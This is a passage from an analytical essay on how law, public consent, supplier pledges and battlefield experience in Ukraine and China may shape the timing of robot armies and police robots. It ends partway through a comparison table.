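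A treaty would also come late. The CCW's parties adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in October 1995, and it came into force in July 1998. If they adopted one on autonomous weapons at the end of 2028 and it took as long, it would come into force in the autumn of 2031, nearly three years after the factories in *AI 2027* start making a million robots a month. It would bind only countries that had joined, which might not include the ones with the most robots.

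### Emergencies and soldiers at home

The argument that law will delay police robots assumes that the ordinary rules still apply when a government most wants to use the robots, and on paper most of those rules do. Governments can suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but not the right to life. The Basic Principles also allow no exceptions for political instability or other public emergencies.

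The Human Rights Committee holds soldiers on law enforcement missions to the same standards as the police. In its comment on assemblies, it says the military shouldn't police them except temporarily and in exceptional cases. A military robot policing a city square would have to meet the standards for police, which its designers may never have tried to make it meet.

A government may therefore prefer to say that it is at war. Since September 2025, American forces have killed people on boats that the Trump administration accuses of carrying drugs. Previously, coastguards would have tried to arrest them. The administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Many legal experts reject this claim because an internal armed conflict requires sustained fighting with an organised armed group, so riots don't qualify. According to the UN text of the comment on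 assemblies, even in a real civil war the rules for police still govern force at peaceful protests, and soldiers can target civilians only while those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. But the boat strikes show that a government can act on a disputed legal theory for a long time before any court rules on it.

Courts are slow even when they rule against a government. In June 2025, President Donald Trump sent National Guard troops and Marines to Los Angeles over the governor's objections. In September, a federal judge ruled that the government's use of them there violated the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which generally bars soldiers from policing. In December, the Supreme Court declined to let the president deploy the Guard in Chicago while that case continued. The first of these rulings came almost three months after the troops arrived, and a plotter who needs to hold five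 buildings for three days could finish long before then.

A president can also invoke a stronger law, the Insurrection Act, which is an exception to the ban on using soldiers as police. It lets the president send them to suppress a rebellion or enforce federal law. If an American robot army already existed, it could be permitted to perform some domestic tasks from the day the president signed a proclamation. The deployment would still have to respect people's constitutional rights, and lawsuits would start at once. So in the United States, the law might delay routine robotic policing by years but barely delay an emergency deployment.

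### Rulers who write the law

A dictator can change the rules instead of looking for exceptions to them, and elected governments sometimes loosen them quickly too. In 2014 Peru changed its criminal code to exempt soldiers and police from criminal responsibility if, while on duty, they injured or killed someone with their weapons "or other means of defence". The change also dropped a condition that they use their weapons according to regulations. A ruler with robots could copy this wording, and "other means of defence" would presumably include the robots.

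In the 2014 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns argued for a concerted effort to bring national laws on police use of force into line with international standards. The need for such an effort is evidence that many governments' laws allowed more force than those standards do. Such laws can be invalid under international law, but there is no international police force to enforce it.

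Still, a decree protects those who act on it only while the regime lasts. East German law allowed border guards to shoot at people trying to escape to the West in some circumstances, and the state rewarded guards who did. After reunification, German courts convicted guards and several of the leaders behind the policy, and in 2001 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the convictions it reviewed. Soldiers who know about cases like these may hesitate to fire even when their government says it is legal.

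Robots would remove most of those soldiers from the decision. A ruler with 10,000 robots on the streets might have to reassure only 500 supervisors about the risk of a future trial. If the robots were fully autonomous, the ruler might have to reassure only the few people who give the orders. Those people are probably the hardest to deter, since many of them would already face prison if the regime fell.

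## Consent of the public and of the companies that supply the robots

The few people who command an autonomous police force may not fear a trial, but they still depend on the people who live among the robots and on the companies that make them.

The public can consent to police robots more or less strongly. People approve of the robots if they want them and would vote for them, tolerate them if they might prefer human officers but cooperate anyway, and submit to them if they obey only out of fear.

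An elected government needs the public's approval now and then, as the San Francisco votes showed, and its toleration the rest of the time. A dictator needs only the public's submission to seize five buildings or crush an uprising. Daily policing is harder to run on submission alone, because a small hostile minority can do a lot of damage. Suppose 90% of Americans tolerate police robots and the other 10%, or 34 million people, hate them. If one in a hundred of them attacks a robot each month, a force of 233,000 robots will face 340,000 attacks a month. If one attack in ten destroys the robot, the force will lose about 15% of its machines every month. Harsh punishment would deter many attackers, but the robots would spend much of their time guarding one another.

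### What people say about robots in war and on the street

In late 2020 the polling firm Ipsos surveyed almost 19,000 adults in 28 countries about autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, commissioned the survey. Ipsos explained that these weapons select and attack targets without human intervention, then asked how people felt about their use in war. Of those surveyed, 61% were opposed and 21% were in favour. Two-thirds of the opponents said that letting machines kill crosses a moral line.

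In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz found that Americans became significantly more supportive of autonomous weapons if they feared that other countries or armed groups were developing them. In another experiment, researchers gave each of 999 Americans one of five versions of a story about a UN-mandated counterinsurgency operation. Support depended heavily on whether people thought autonomous weapons made more mistakes than weapons with human operators. An arms race and better AI could therefore both make a robot army more acceptable. Better AI might also make police robots more acceptable, but few voters will want them just because China's police have them.

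Most research on police robots has concerned machines with milder tasks than making arrests. In a survey of 1,194 Chinese police officers, respondents preferred a "crime-fighting" robot to a "service" robot for public relations, but the crime-fighting robot did tasks such as surveillance and investigation, not arrests. In a survey experiment on AI in American policing, the public clearly preferred its use by a local sheriff to its use by the FBI. If the same is true of robots, a national robot force would start with less public support than a sheriff's force using the same machines.

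People may also be less willing to accept robots they see in daily life. Semafor reports that in a 2026 survey by the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy and the pollster YouGov, most Americans were comfortable with robots in stock rooms and on loading docks, but only 39% were comfortable with them at a self-checkout. Most people would never meet a military robot, but they would see patrol robots near their homes.

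But the people who approve of police robots don't have to be the ones the robots use force on. The political science site Good Authority, discussing a survey on protest, describes Americans as quite hostile to protest and quite willing to see police use lethal tactics against it. The survey wasn't about robots, but it suggests that a majority in a democracy could approve of riot robots while the protesters submit to them without consenting.

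To learn which use people would accept first, researchers would have to ask the same people about both. *Trusting Robocop* (Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues, 2019) comes fairly close. Its 200 participants watched a video of an autonomous guard robot using a non-lethal device on a visitor, then rated how much they wanted such robots in military, commercial and home settings. But the study mainly compared men and women, and guarding a door is much the same job on a base as in a shopping centre. Nobody seems to have asked one sample to compare a robot that shoots enemy soldiers with a robot that arrests citizens. Separate surveys are a poor substitute because they differ in more than the setting. If 61% of one sample oppose autonomous killing in war and 40% of another oppose remotely controlled patrols, the difference may be due to the killing or the autonomy rather than to where the robots work.

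### Whether people would obey a robot

Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that their belief in the legitimacy of the authorities explained their obedience to the law better than their fear of punishment did. How fairly the police treated people strongly affected that belief. A robot might do well by this standard because it never loses its temper and can explain its actions patiently at any hour, but it might do badly if people feel that a machine can't really listen to them.

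There is little direct evidence on whether people obey police robots, but there is some on whether they obey robots in general. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier and colleagues had a person or a small humanoid robot tell participants to keep renaming computer files, a task dull enough that most wanted to stop. Of those with a human experimenter, 86% continued for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% of those with the robot. If people obeyed officers and police robots at these rates, 140 out of 1,000 people stopped on the street would refuse to obey an officer and 540 would refuse to obey a robot, so robots would have to use force almost four times as often. The real gap could be much smaller, because the experiment had fewer than 30 participants and the robot was the size of a toddler and couldn't arrest anyone.

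People may obey a robot more readily in an emergency. When Robinette and colleagues (2016) filled a building with artificial smoke and set off the alarm, all 26 participants followed a guide robot, including those it had just led badly. But they thought the robot was helping them, and a person under arrest is unlikely to think that.

We know even less about whether robots would change trust in the police as a whole. Researchers disagree about the effects of brutality by human officers, which they have studied for much longer. Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016) estimated that people in Milwaukee made about 22,000 fewer emergency calls in the year after a newspaper reported that officers had beaten an unarmed man. Michael Zoorob (2020) reanalysed the data and found no significant drop once he left out the final week, which was an outlier.

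### New York's robot dog

In 2020 the New York Police Department (NYPD) began testing Digidog, a $74,000 robot dog from the American company Boston Dynamics. The robot was unarmed and an operator steered it, but critics still disliked it, especially after police took it to a public housing complex. Brad Hoylman, the state senator for the district, said the residents "deserve policing that is humane and human", Police Magazine reported. The NYPD replied that the robot kept officers out of danger and cost less than robots it already had. In 2021 the department ended the trial months early and cancelled a $94,200 contract, according to Police Magazine.

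Digidog returned to the NYPD in April 2023 under a new mayor, Eric Adams. Matthews (2023), in *Robotic police dog 'Digidog' rejoins NYPD*, reports that the police commissioner promised a transparent rollout in close collaboration with the public. But according to ABC7 New York, Adams said, "A few loud people were opposed to it and we took a step back," and added that this was not how he operated. *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), a policy the NYPD updated in February 2026, a month after another new mayor took office, still includes Digidog.

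Resistance to the NYPD's Digidog robot lasted about two years. The city's law on surveillance technology, the POST Act, requires the police to publish their policies but not to get the city council's approval, so opponents had no council vote to win in 2023. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* reviews how far the NYPD complied with the Act when it introduced Digidog and four other technologies. Opponents might also have fought harder if the robot had carried a weapon.

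### Axon's drones

Axon, which makes the Taser electric-shock weapon, asked its ethics board to assess a plan to put Tasers on police drones. The board considered it for more than a year. According to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*, the 12 members quickly ruled out crowd control and border patrol but took seriously the idea of stopping a gunman from a distance. They voted 8–4 against a trial. Barry Friedman, who chaired the board, said that some members couldn't trust 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality with the weapon, however well Axon designed it.

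A few weeks later, in May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced Taser drones for schools, which the board had never considered. Nine of its members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

Axon and its ethics board disagreed about whether armed drones would reduce harm. Axon estimated that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal shootings, but didn't share its analysis, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Former board members warned that police would use force more often if they could do it remotely. American police shoot and kill about 1,000 people a year. Both sides could be right, because the drones might prevent 570 of those deaths and also add 5,000 Taser shocks to people whom officers would otherwise have persuaded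 to cooperate.

Axon was promoting the idea again by January 2023. That July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, but it had not yet shipped any Taser drones. In November 2026 it agreed to become the exclusive seller of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada (Roebuck, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S.*, 2026). The agreement isn't a decision to arm the drones, but Skydio has become less opposed to weapons. The company had published a promise not to weaponise its drones. In June its chief executive, Adam Bry, answered a question about the military by saying that this was "not our place to decide" (DroneXL, *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder*, 2026). EFF, an American digital rights group, fears that police will also benefit from this change, because companies' own ethics currently restrain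 armed police drones more than any law does.

Meanwhile, other companies have taken up the idea of armed drones in schools. Blad (2026) reports that eight schools in Florida and Georgia plan to test drones that fire pepper balls and ram attackers. Deltona High School, which has 1,700 students, is due to get 39 of them, all flown by remote pilots. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), by July at least nine schools in three states were due to get such drones, which teachers would be able to activate. EFF argues that nobody has shown that the drones work against a real attacker, who might shoot at one and hit the children fleeing behind it.

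The resistance therefore delayed armed school drones by about four years and kept Tasers off them. It has been more effective for protests, since no American company seems to be openly selling armed drones for crowd control. Schools may have come first because almost nobody sympathises with a school shooter, while thousands of voters sympathise with the protesters at any large protest.

### What the robot makers promised

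In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and China's Unitree promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible". The letter, ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, exempts existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. It includes no penalty for breaking the promise.

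The pledge may restrict armies more than police. An army wants robots that carry guns, but a police robot that holds a man down with its hands carries no weapon. A signatory could probably sell thousands of these without breaking the pledge.

The companies also had a commercial reason to sign. Robert Playter, then head of Boston Dynamics, said the public had to be able to trust robots before society would broadly accept them, according to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022). Suppose a company earns $95 million a year from warehouses and could earn $5 million from armed police robots. If one ugly video would cost it a tenth of its warehouse business, it should turn the police down. But few companies would put their warehouse sales ahead of a government order for 2 million robots.

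Unitree matters most here because it sells so many robots. *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* (Sun, 2026) puts Unitree's share of the market for four-legged robots at over 60% by 2023. In 2024, Chinese troops exercised with a robot dog that had a rifle on its back. The research firm Kharon asked Unitree about the use of its robots in Chinese military exercises and got no answer. Even if Unitree has kept its promise, anyone with a workshop can buy one of its consumer robot dogs on Amazon and attach a gun to it.

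### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Robots also need software, and one supplier has refused two uses relevant to both armies and police. The Pentagon wanted four leading AI companies to allow it to use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. In February 2026, Anthropic still refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for the weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

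These reasons could lead to very different dates. Better AI would weaken the objection to autonomous weapons but not the objection to surveillance, which it might even strengthen, because a more capable system can watch more people. If Anthropic kept to its reasons, it might help to run a robot army years before it would help a government to watch its own population. But neither refusal covers most police work. A supervised robot that arrests a burglar is not a fully autonomous weapon, and it can do so without watching anyone else.

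A senior official told Axios that there was a large grey area around both limits, and that the Pentagon couldn't negotiate with a supplier over each use or risk Claude, Anthropic's model, unexpectedly blocking one. The official also said an Anthropic executive had asked, in a way that implied disapproval, whether the military used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations.

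In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain under two different laws, and courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the two designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, according to Fortune (2026). In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so, but it had not decided by 20 November.

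The Pentagon doesn't have to wait for the answer, because Lin's ruling left it free to change suppliers. It planned to finish phasing out Anthropic's products by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars. But the refusal probably delayed the Pentagon by months at most. The official had admitted that rivals were "just behind" in specialised government work. The official also said that one of the other three companies had already accepted the Pentagon's terms in February and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic.

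A supplier's refusal works as a veto only if no other supplier will take its place. If three companies could supply the software and each had an 80% chance of refusing, all three would refuse about half the time. With ten companies, all would refuse only 11% of the time. These figures assume that each company decides independently, but companies may refuse together out of solidarity, or one may hurry to sign a contract that another has turned down.

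Anthropic can restrict the use of Claude by contract or by training. A contract works only if the customer obeys it, and Anthropic may not know what the customer is doing. Training can make the model refuse even if no one at Anthropic knows about the request. The appeals court noted that such restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once, and counted them as evidence for the Pentagon's case. A government that wants obedient robots will therefore look for a model without such restrictions or one it can retrain.

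A company that steers robots from its own data centres could withdraw its consent after the sale, even in the middle of a massacre. A ruler who foresees this will insist on running the software himself. A dictator can also arrest the company's managers.

### When fear is enough

People who objected to Digidog and the Taser drones could vote, resign or complain to a newspaper. A ruler who can frighten people doesn't need their approval and may not need to use his robots much either, as with Amodei's swarm. Human Rights Watch warns that the mere threat of autonomous weapons, especially if abusive governments have them, could scare people away from peaceful protest.

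A few robots could have a large effect in this way. Suppose a ruler posts fifty armed robots at the edge of a square, and everyone expects them to hurt a hundred people however many turn up. In a crowd of 10,000, each person runs a 1% risk. If that keeps 9,000 of them at home, the risk for the other 1,000 rises to 10%, and most of them will probably stay away too. The robots could therefore empty the square without touching anyone, even though fifty of them could never arrest 10,000 people.

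Robots that are bad at telling violent people from peaceful ones might even be better at intimidating protesters. Someone who trusts a robot to pick out only stone-throwers can hold a banner without fear. If only one flag in six is correct, peaceful people have good reason to be afraid, and they can still protect themselves by staying at home. A ruler could therefore start to intimidate protesters with robots, perhaps straight from the army, well before the capability date for policing protests. This is the best case for the carry-over argument, at least for protest.

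Nobody seems to have measured whether armed robots keep people away from protests. People in Gaza continued to demonstrate after drones gassed them, so the effect has limits when people are angry enough. Frightened people also hide their opinions from the ruler. Timur Kuran argued in *Now Out of Never* (1991) that the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone because East Europeans had concealed how much they disliked their governments. Once some of them protested openly and came to no harm, many others joined in. Robots that reliably hurt the first few protesters might prevent this, but a ruler who relied on them would have little idea how many people would protest if the robots failed.

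## What armies and police forces have fielded so far

The robots that police had on the streets by late 2026 were unlikely to frighten many people away from a protest. Most of them directed traffic, filmed from the air or inspected suspicious packages. Armies, by contrast, were killing people with drones every day. Whether armies are ahead depends on the measure, which could be the number of machines, their autonomy, the force used with them, or how few people are needed for the same work. A speed camera uses no force, but it is more autonomous than a drone that destroys a tank, because it catches drivers all day without an operator and the drone usually needs a pilot.

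Armies in 2026 had far more robots than police forces and used them with far more force. Some Chinese police robots needed less steering than nearly all of Ukraine's ground robots, though the police robots had a much easier task. Neither armies nor police could show that robots had greatly reduced the number of people they needed.

### Fifteen robots in Hangzhou

On 1 May 2026, traffic police in the Chinese city of Hangzhou put 15 humanoid robots on duty around West Lake and the main shopping districts. Each robot is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kilograms and moves on wheels. It uses cameras and radar to detect e-bike riders without helmets, e-bikes carrying passengers, vehicles over the stop line and pedestrians crossing against the lights, according to AsiaOne. It also makes traffic-police gestures in time with the traffic lights and gives directions to tourists.

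When the robot detects a violation, it asks the person to stop. People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) describes one telling "the gentleman in black" that he had crossed the stop line and asking him to reverse, which he did. If someone ignores three reminders, the robot sends a record to a police centre. A human officer decides what to do, according to The Next Web's *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*. The robot can't fine, stop or arrest anyone.

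SUPCON, which makes the robots, says they issued more than 170,000 warnings by August and helped cut helmetless riding and stop-line violations by more than 40%. It also says the robots recognise violations with over 95% accuracy. The Next Web points out that nobody has published an independent audit. If one warning in twenty was wrong, the robots issued more than 8,500 mistaken warnings.

It's also unclear how much the robots work. SUPCON told reporters that they operate from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., while The Next Web reported eight to nine hours a day. But People's Daily reported on 26 June that they had worked a total of 647.7 hours since 1 May. Fifteen robots working eight hours a day would have worked about 6,700 hours by then. If the total is complete, each robot worked about 46 minutes a day, and all 15 together worked as many hours a week as two officers. At SUPCON's figure of 11 hours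 a day, they would match about 29 officers, provided that each robot frees an officer for work elsewhere. At the crossing that People's Daily visited, a human officer was directing traffic on the other side of the road.

### Other Chinese robots, on the street and on display

SUPCON had nearly 50 of these robots in about eight cities by August and expected to have almost 200 by the end of the year. Other makers supply some cities. In Wuhu, a robot called Intelligent Police Unit R001 directs traffic. In Shenzhen, a robot has managed a junction since March with no officers on site, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026). It blows a whistle at violators before correcting them. The authorities plan to have robots help with drink-driving checks, accident scenes and evidence collection. Similar robots have appeared in Chengdu, according to the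 same article.

UBTech won a $37 million contract to supply its Walker S2 humanoid robots to the Fangchenggang crossing on China's border with Vietnam, where deployment was due to begin in December 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *China Deploys Robots to Patrol Border Crossings as 'Embodied AI' Goes Public*, the planned tasks include guiding queues, answering travellers' questions, patrolling corridors and checking the seals on containers. The robots are also supposed to alert human officials if a crowd seems likely to cause trouble.

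A few Chinese police robots come closer to making arrests. Tokson describes patrol robots that recognise a wanted person's face and follow the person until officers arrive, and others that knock suspects over or fire a net at them. He doesn't say how many there are or describe a particular arrest, so they may be rare.

Riot-control humanoids seem to be at an earlier stage. The OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026) lists robots for riot control among the products that Chinese companies showed at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing. The entry names no police force that has bought or used a riot-control humanoid. It is weak evidence even that companies showed such robots, because an AI wrote the summary and the explanation below it is about an aggressive shop robot.

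Companies often exhibit police robots that never become common. At a defence exhibition in 2010, Israeli riot police showed a robot that fired paintballs. Sixteen years later, such ground robots are still not normal riot equipment anywhere. Michael White, a criminologist, told Har and Lauer that companies had made special explosive charges for ending standoffs, but police departments didn't want them.

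### Police drones and robot dogs elsewhere

American police have many more flying robots than walking ones. Dan Gettinger of Bard College counted at least 1,578 state and local police, fire and emergency agencies with drones in 2020, and the number has grown since. Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018. A pilot at headquarters flies the drone, which often arrives before any officer and sometimes shows that nobody needs to go. The city had made roughly 20,000 such flights by 2025, and many other departments have copied the program.

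Robot dogs are much scarcer. New York withdrew one after protests but now has two. Tokson lists others with the Massachusetts State Police and in Los Angeles, Honolulu, Miami, Houston, St. Petersburg and Michigan. Boston Dynamics counted more than 60 bomb squads and tactical teams in the United States and Canada using its robot dog by late 2025. An operator steers the robot, and the teams mostly use it to look inside dangerous buildings and open doors.

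About a dozen American departments also have a 400-pound, cone-shaped patrol robot with cameras and 16 microphones, according to Tokson. New York tried one in the Times Square subway station and withdrew it in early 2024 after a few months. Officers had to accompany it on patrol, so it added to their work. Singapore's police have had two patrol robots at Changi Airport since 2023. None of these robots makes arrests.

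### What ground robots do in Ukraine

Ukraine has far more ground robots than all these police forces combined. Its manufacturers delivered 15,000 to front-line units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. In April 2026 the defence ministry planned to contract 25,000 more in the first half of the year, Military Times (2026) reported. By the summer it had ordered over 22,000, somewhat short of the plan but nearly double its orders for all of 2025, according to the ministry's *Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026* (2026). That is more than a hundred times the number of traffic robots SUPCON hoped to have on Chinese streets by December.

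Ukraine has fewer robots at any moment than it orders, because it loses them quickly at the front. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that one brigade was losing two to five a day. At that rate, 22,000 robots would supply only 12 to 30 such brigades for a year. By May 2026, 230 Ukrainian units were using ground robots, though most presumably lose fewer than that brigade did.

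The robots also carried out more supply and evacuation missions, rising from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026). They carried out 31,398 in October, according to Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026).

An individual robot may still spend most of its time parked. A soldier quoted by the Lowy Institute said his unit's Termit, a common tracked model, made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move. That is about 20 hours a week, compared with 134 for a police robot on duty 80% of the time. The Termit's record is therefore weak evidence that a robot could maintain a constant presence, although mud and enemy fire make its hours much harder than a police robot's would be.

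### How much of the work is combat

The ministry's monthly figures leave out combat. The best available figure for combat's share of robot tasks comes from the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion for ground robots. According to Bidochko, about 95% of the brigade's robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2% are combat. If the rest of the army had the same mix, October's total would imply about 660 combat missions, or 21 a day.

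The real number is probably lower, because this brigade uses ground robots more aggressively than most. Tencore, which makes the Termit and has delivered more than 4,000 robots, says only "a very small number" do combat work (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* counted only dozens of robot assaults by September, though that count excludes other combat work, such as guarding a trench.

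Robots also carry supplies and evacuate soldiers. Bidochko describes a soldier who spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. The Russians destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, but the seventh completed a 64-kilometre trip and brought him back alive. If six rescue teams had gone on foot instead, a dozen or more people might have died. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons of supplies in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later, and the brigade says they now carry out all its battlefield evacuations.

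Robots have attacked on their own a few times. In April 2026, RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* called the capture a milestone but warned against making too much of it, since infantry can climb and wade through terrain that stops wheels and tracks. In July, an unmanned boat carried a robot with a machine gun to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot drove ashore and opened fire. In November, Russian drones stopped 28 robots, which carried grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons and explosives, according to the Russian accounts in Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*.

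Aerial drones do much more of the killing than ground robots. Ukraine makes millions of them a year, and its commander in chief said they flew about 304,000 missions in November 2025 and accounted for around 60% of all strikes. Even in their record month, ground robots carried out only about a tenth as many missions. Ukraine's robot army therefore consists mostly of aerial drones, with ground robots carrying supplies. Those ground robots could already bring water and shields to a police line, but they couldn't help officers make arrests.

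### Russia's robots

Russia has at least 32 models of ground robot and has used at least 20 of them in combat, according to Bidochko. He thinks Russia runs far fewer robotic supply missions by air and ground than Ukraine. No reliable figure for Russian production in 2026 seems to exist, but Ukraine's claims about Russian losses give a rough idea. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's tally was 3,213 for the entire war up to 23 November. The figure of over 4,000 may include robots that Russia could repair, or count some robots more than once. Both figures suggest that Russia has fielded thousands of ground robots.

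Ukraine also says these losses are forcing Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. If so, an army can lose robots faster than it can replace them, and may then have to use people again. Russia's main robotic strength is in the air too, where it launches thousands of long-range attack drones a month. Most of them fly by themselves to targets that people have chosen.

### Humanoids at the front

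According to The Next Web, the American company Foundation Future Industries sent two Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine in February 2026 and calls this the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat theatre. The robots mainly did supply work. They can carry only about 20 kilograms, aren't waterproof and lack the battery life for large-scale use, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* (2026).

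Each Phantom humanoid costs about $150,000. A ground vehicle at the front can carry up to 450 pounds, about ten times as much as a Phantom, so even at $30,000 the vehicle costs about one-fiftieth as much per pound carried. To be worth the money, the humanoid would have to do something a wheeled vehicle can't, such as climb stairs. Police need to climb stairs every day, so they may have more use for a humanoid than an army fighting across fields does.

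Foundation plans to send an improved model with twice the carrying capacity and wants its robots in the American armed forces within 12 to 18 months. It has $24 million in government research contracts. For now, the Pentagon is spending modestly on ground robots in general. UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots* (2026) reports that the Pentagon committed just over $115 million to ground robots in 2026 and is pursuing more complex autonomous systems than Ukraine is.

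### Who steers them

Most Ukrainian ground robots still need a driver. Drivers control them by radio, which the enemy can jam, or by fibre-optic cable, which limits range and can snap. The head of Ark Robotics, a drone company, estimates that at most 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous, according to Bidochko, and each extra drone generally needs another operator.

Armies are starting to use AI for steering and targeting. Katola reports that Tencore's AI drove ground robots over a 17-hour front-line route with the Achilles brigade. Tencore calls it a world first, though in an interview published in November it said only "maybe" about an AI-driven mission in the summer. The machine gun that went ashore at Kinburn had AI-assisted targeting. Some aerial attack drones can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target a pilot has picked, which helps when jamming cuts the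 link.

The Hangzhou robots have more autonomy than nearly all of these ground robots, because they drive themselves between set positions and choose whom to warn. But they work on smooth roads in a friendly city with good signal reception.

Ukraine and Hangzhou also need people for different reasons. Ukraine needs many of its operators because software can't yet drive reliably through mud, craters and jamming, while Hangzhou needs officers because somebody with legal authority has to decide on penalties and deal with people who refuse to stop. Better driving software would let Ukraine give each operator more robots, but it would hardly reduce the number of officers Hangzhou needs.

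So far, Ukraine's robots have done more to protect soldiers than to reduce the number needed. RAND notes that remote operation doesn't drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, but it keeps the operator alive when the robot is destroyed. The Ukrainian General Staff estimated in a 2024 model that the systematic use of ground robots could cut losses in the units they support by up to 30%. That is a good reason for an army to buy robots even if each one needs its own operator. Police in most countries lose far fewer people, so they have less to gain from robots that protect staff without replacing many of them.

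### The bomb-disposal robot

Bomb-disposal robots have already gone from an army to the police, and one eventually killed someone. In 1972, when the British Army was losing bomb-disposal officers in Northern Ireland, Lieutenant-Colonel Peter Miller turned the chassis of an electric wheelbarrow into a remotely controlled machine that could attach a tow rope to a car bomb. The army called it Wheelbarrow. Later versions had cameras and a device that broke up bombs with a jet of water. The army lost hundreds of them, many while doing work that could have killed a soldier.

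American police bomb squads had similar robots by the 1980s, so the move from army to police took roughly ten years. The move was easy because a bomb in a parked car is much the same problem for a soldier in Belfast as for a police officer in Texas, and few people object to risking a robot instead of an officer.

Police then found other uses for their robots, such as looking into rooms and carrying phones to people who had barricaded themselves in. In 2014, police in Albuquerque used one to release tear gas in a motel room. American soldiers in Iraq had already used robots to kill. In *Wired for War* (2009), P. W. Singer describes them attaching mines to a small scouting robot and using it to kill insurgents. About a decade after those soldiers, American police also killed someone with a robot, during an attack in Dallas on 7 and 8 July 2016. A gunman had killed five officers and injured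 nine other people. After negotiations failed, officers fixed about a pound of explosive to their bomb robot's arm, steered it close to him and set it off.

That was 44 years after the first Wheelbarrow and about 30 years after police began to use such robots. The technology explains little of the delay, since any robot that can place a tool beside a bomb can also carry explosives to a person. Police needed an extreme situation and a commander willing to improvise. American police don't appear to have killed anyone else this way in the ten years since, so a first use can be a poor guide to when a practice will become common.

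### Surveillance drones

Large surveillance drones also moved from military to police use. The United States sent Predators over Bosnia in 1995, and American border officials began to fly an unarmed version ten years later, in 2005. In a well-documented case six years after that, one of their drones helped a North Dakota sheriff arrest members of a ranching family after a dispute over six stray cows.

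The US military and the CIA had armed Predator drones by late 2001, but 25 years later no American police force is known to fly one. A police department would have little or no lawful use for a missile, and it can get a drone's camera without one.

Small drones mostly reached police through the civilian market, without an army having to develop them first. Companies sold them to hobbyists and film-makers, and by the mid-2010s police were buying the same models. Ukrainian soldiers began using small drones in huge numbers after the Russian invasion of 2022, and were soon dropping grenades from many of them. Police in most countries, however, still use them mainly as cameras.

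### Which tasks machines do now

Detaining is the task robots have done least of the six in the table. The nearest military equivalent is surrender. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade reported that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its robots and that drones had then led them to Ukrainian lines. The soldiers complied because they faced an explosion if they refused, a threat that a shoplifter who ignores a robot doesn't face.

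| Task | Police use | Who controls it | Military use | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Camera drones in many countries; traffic robots in China | Pilots fly most drones; the Hangzhou robots detect violations by themselves | Aerial drones across the whole front in Ukraine | Mostly pilots |
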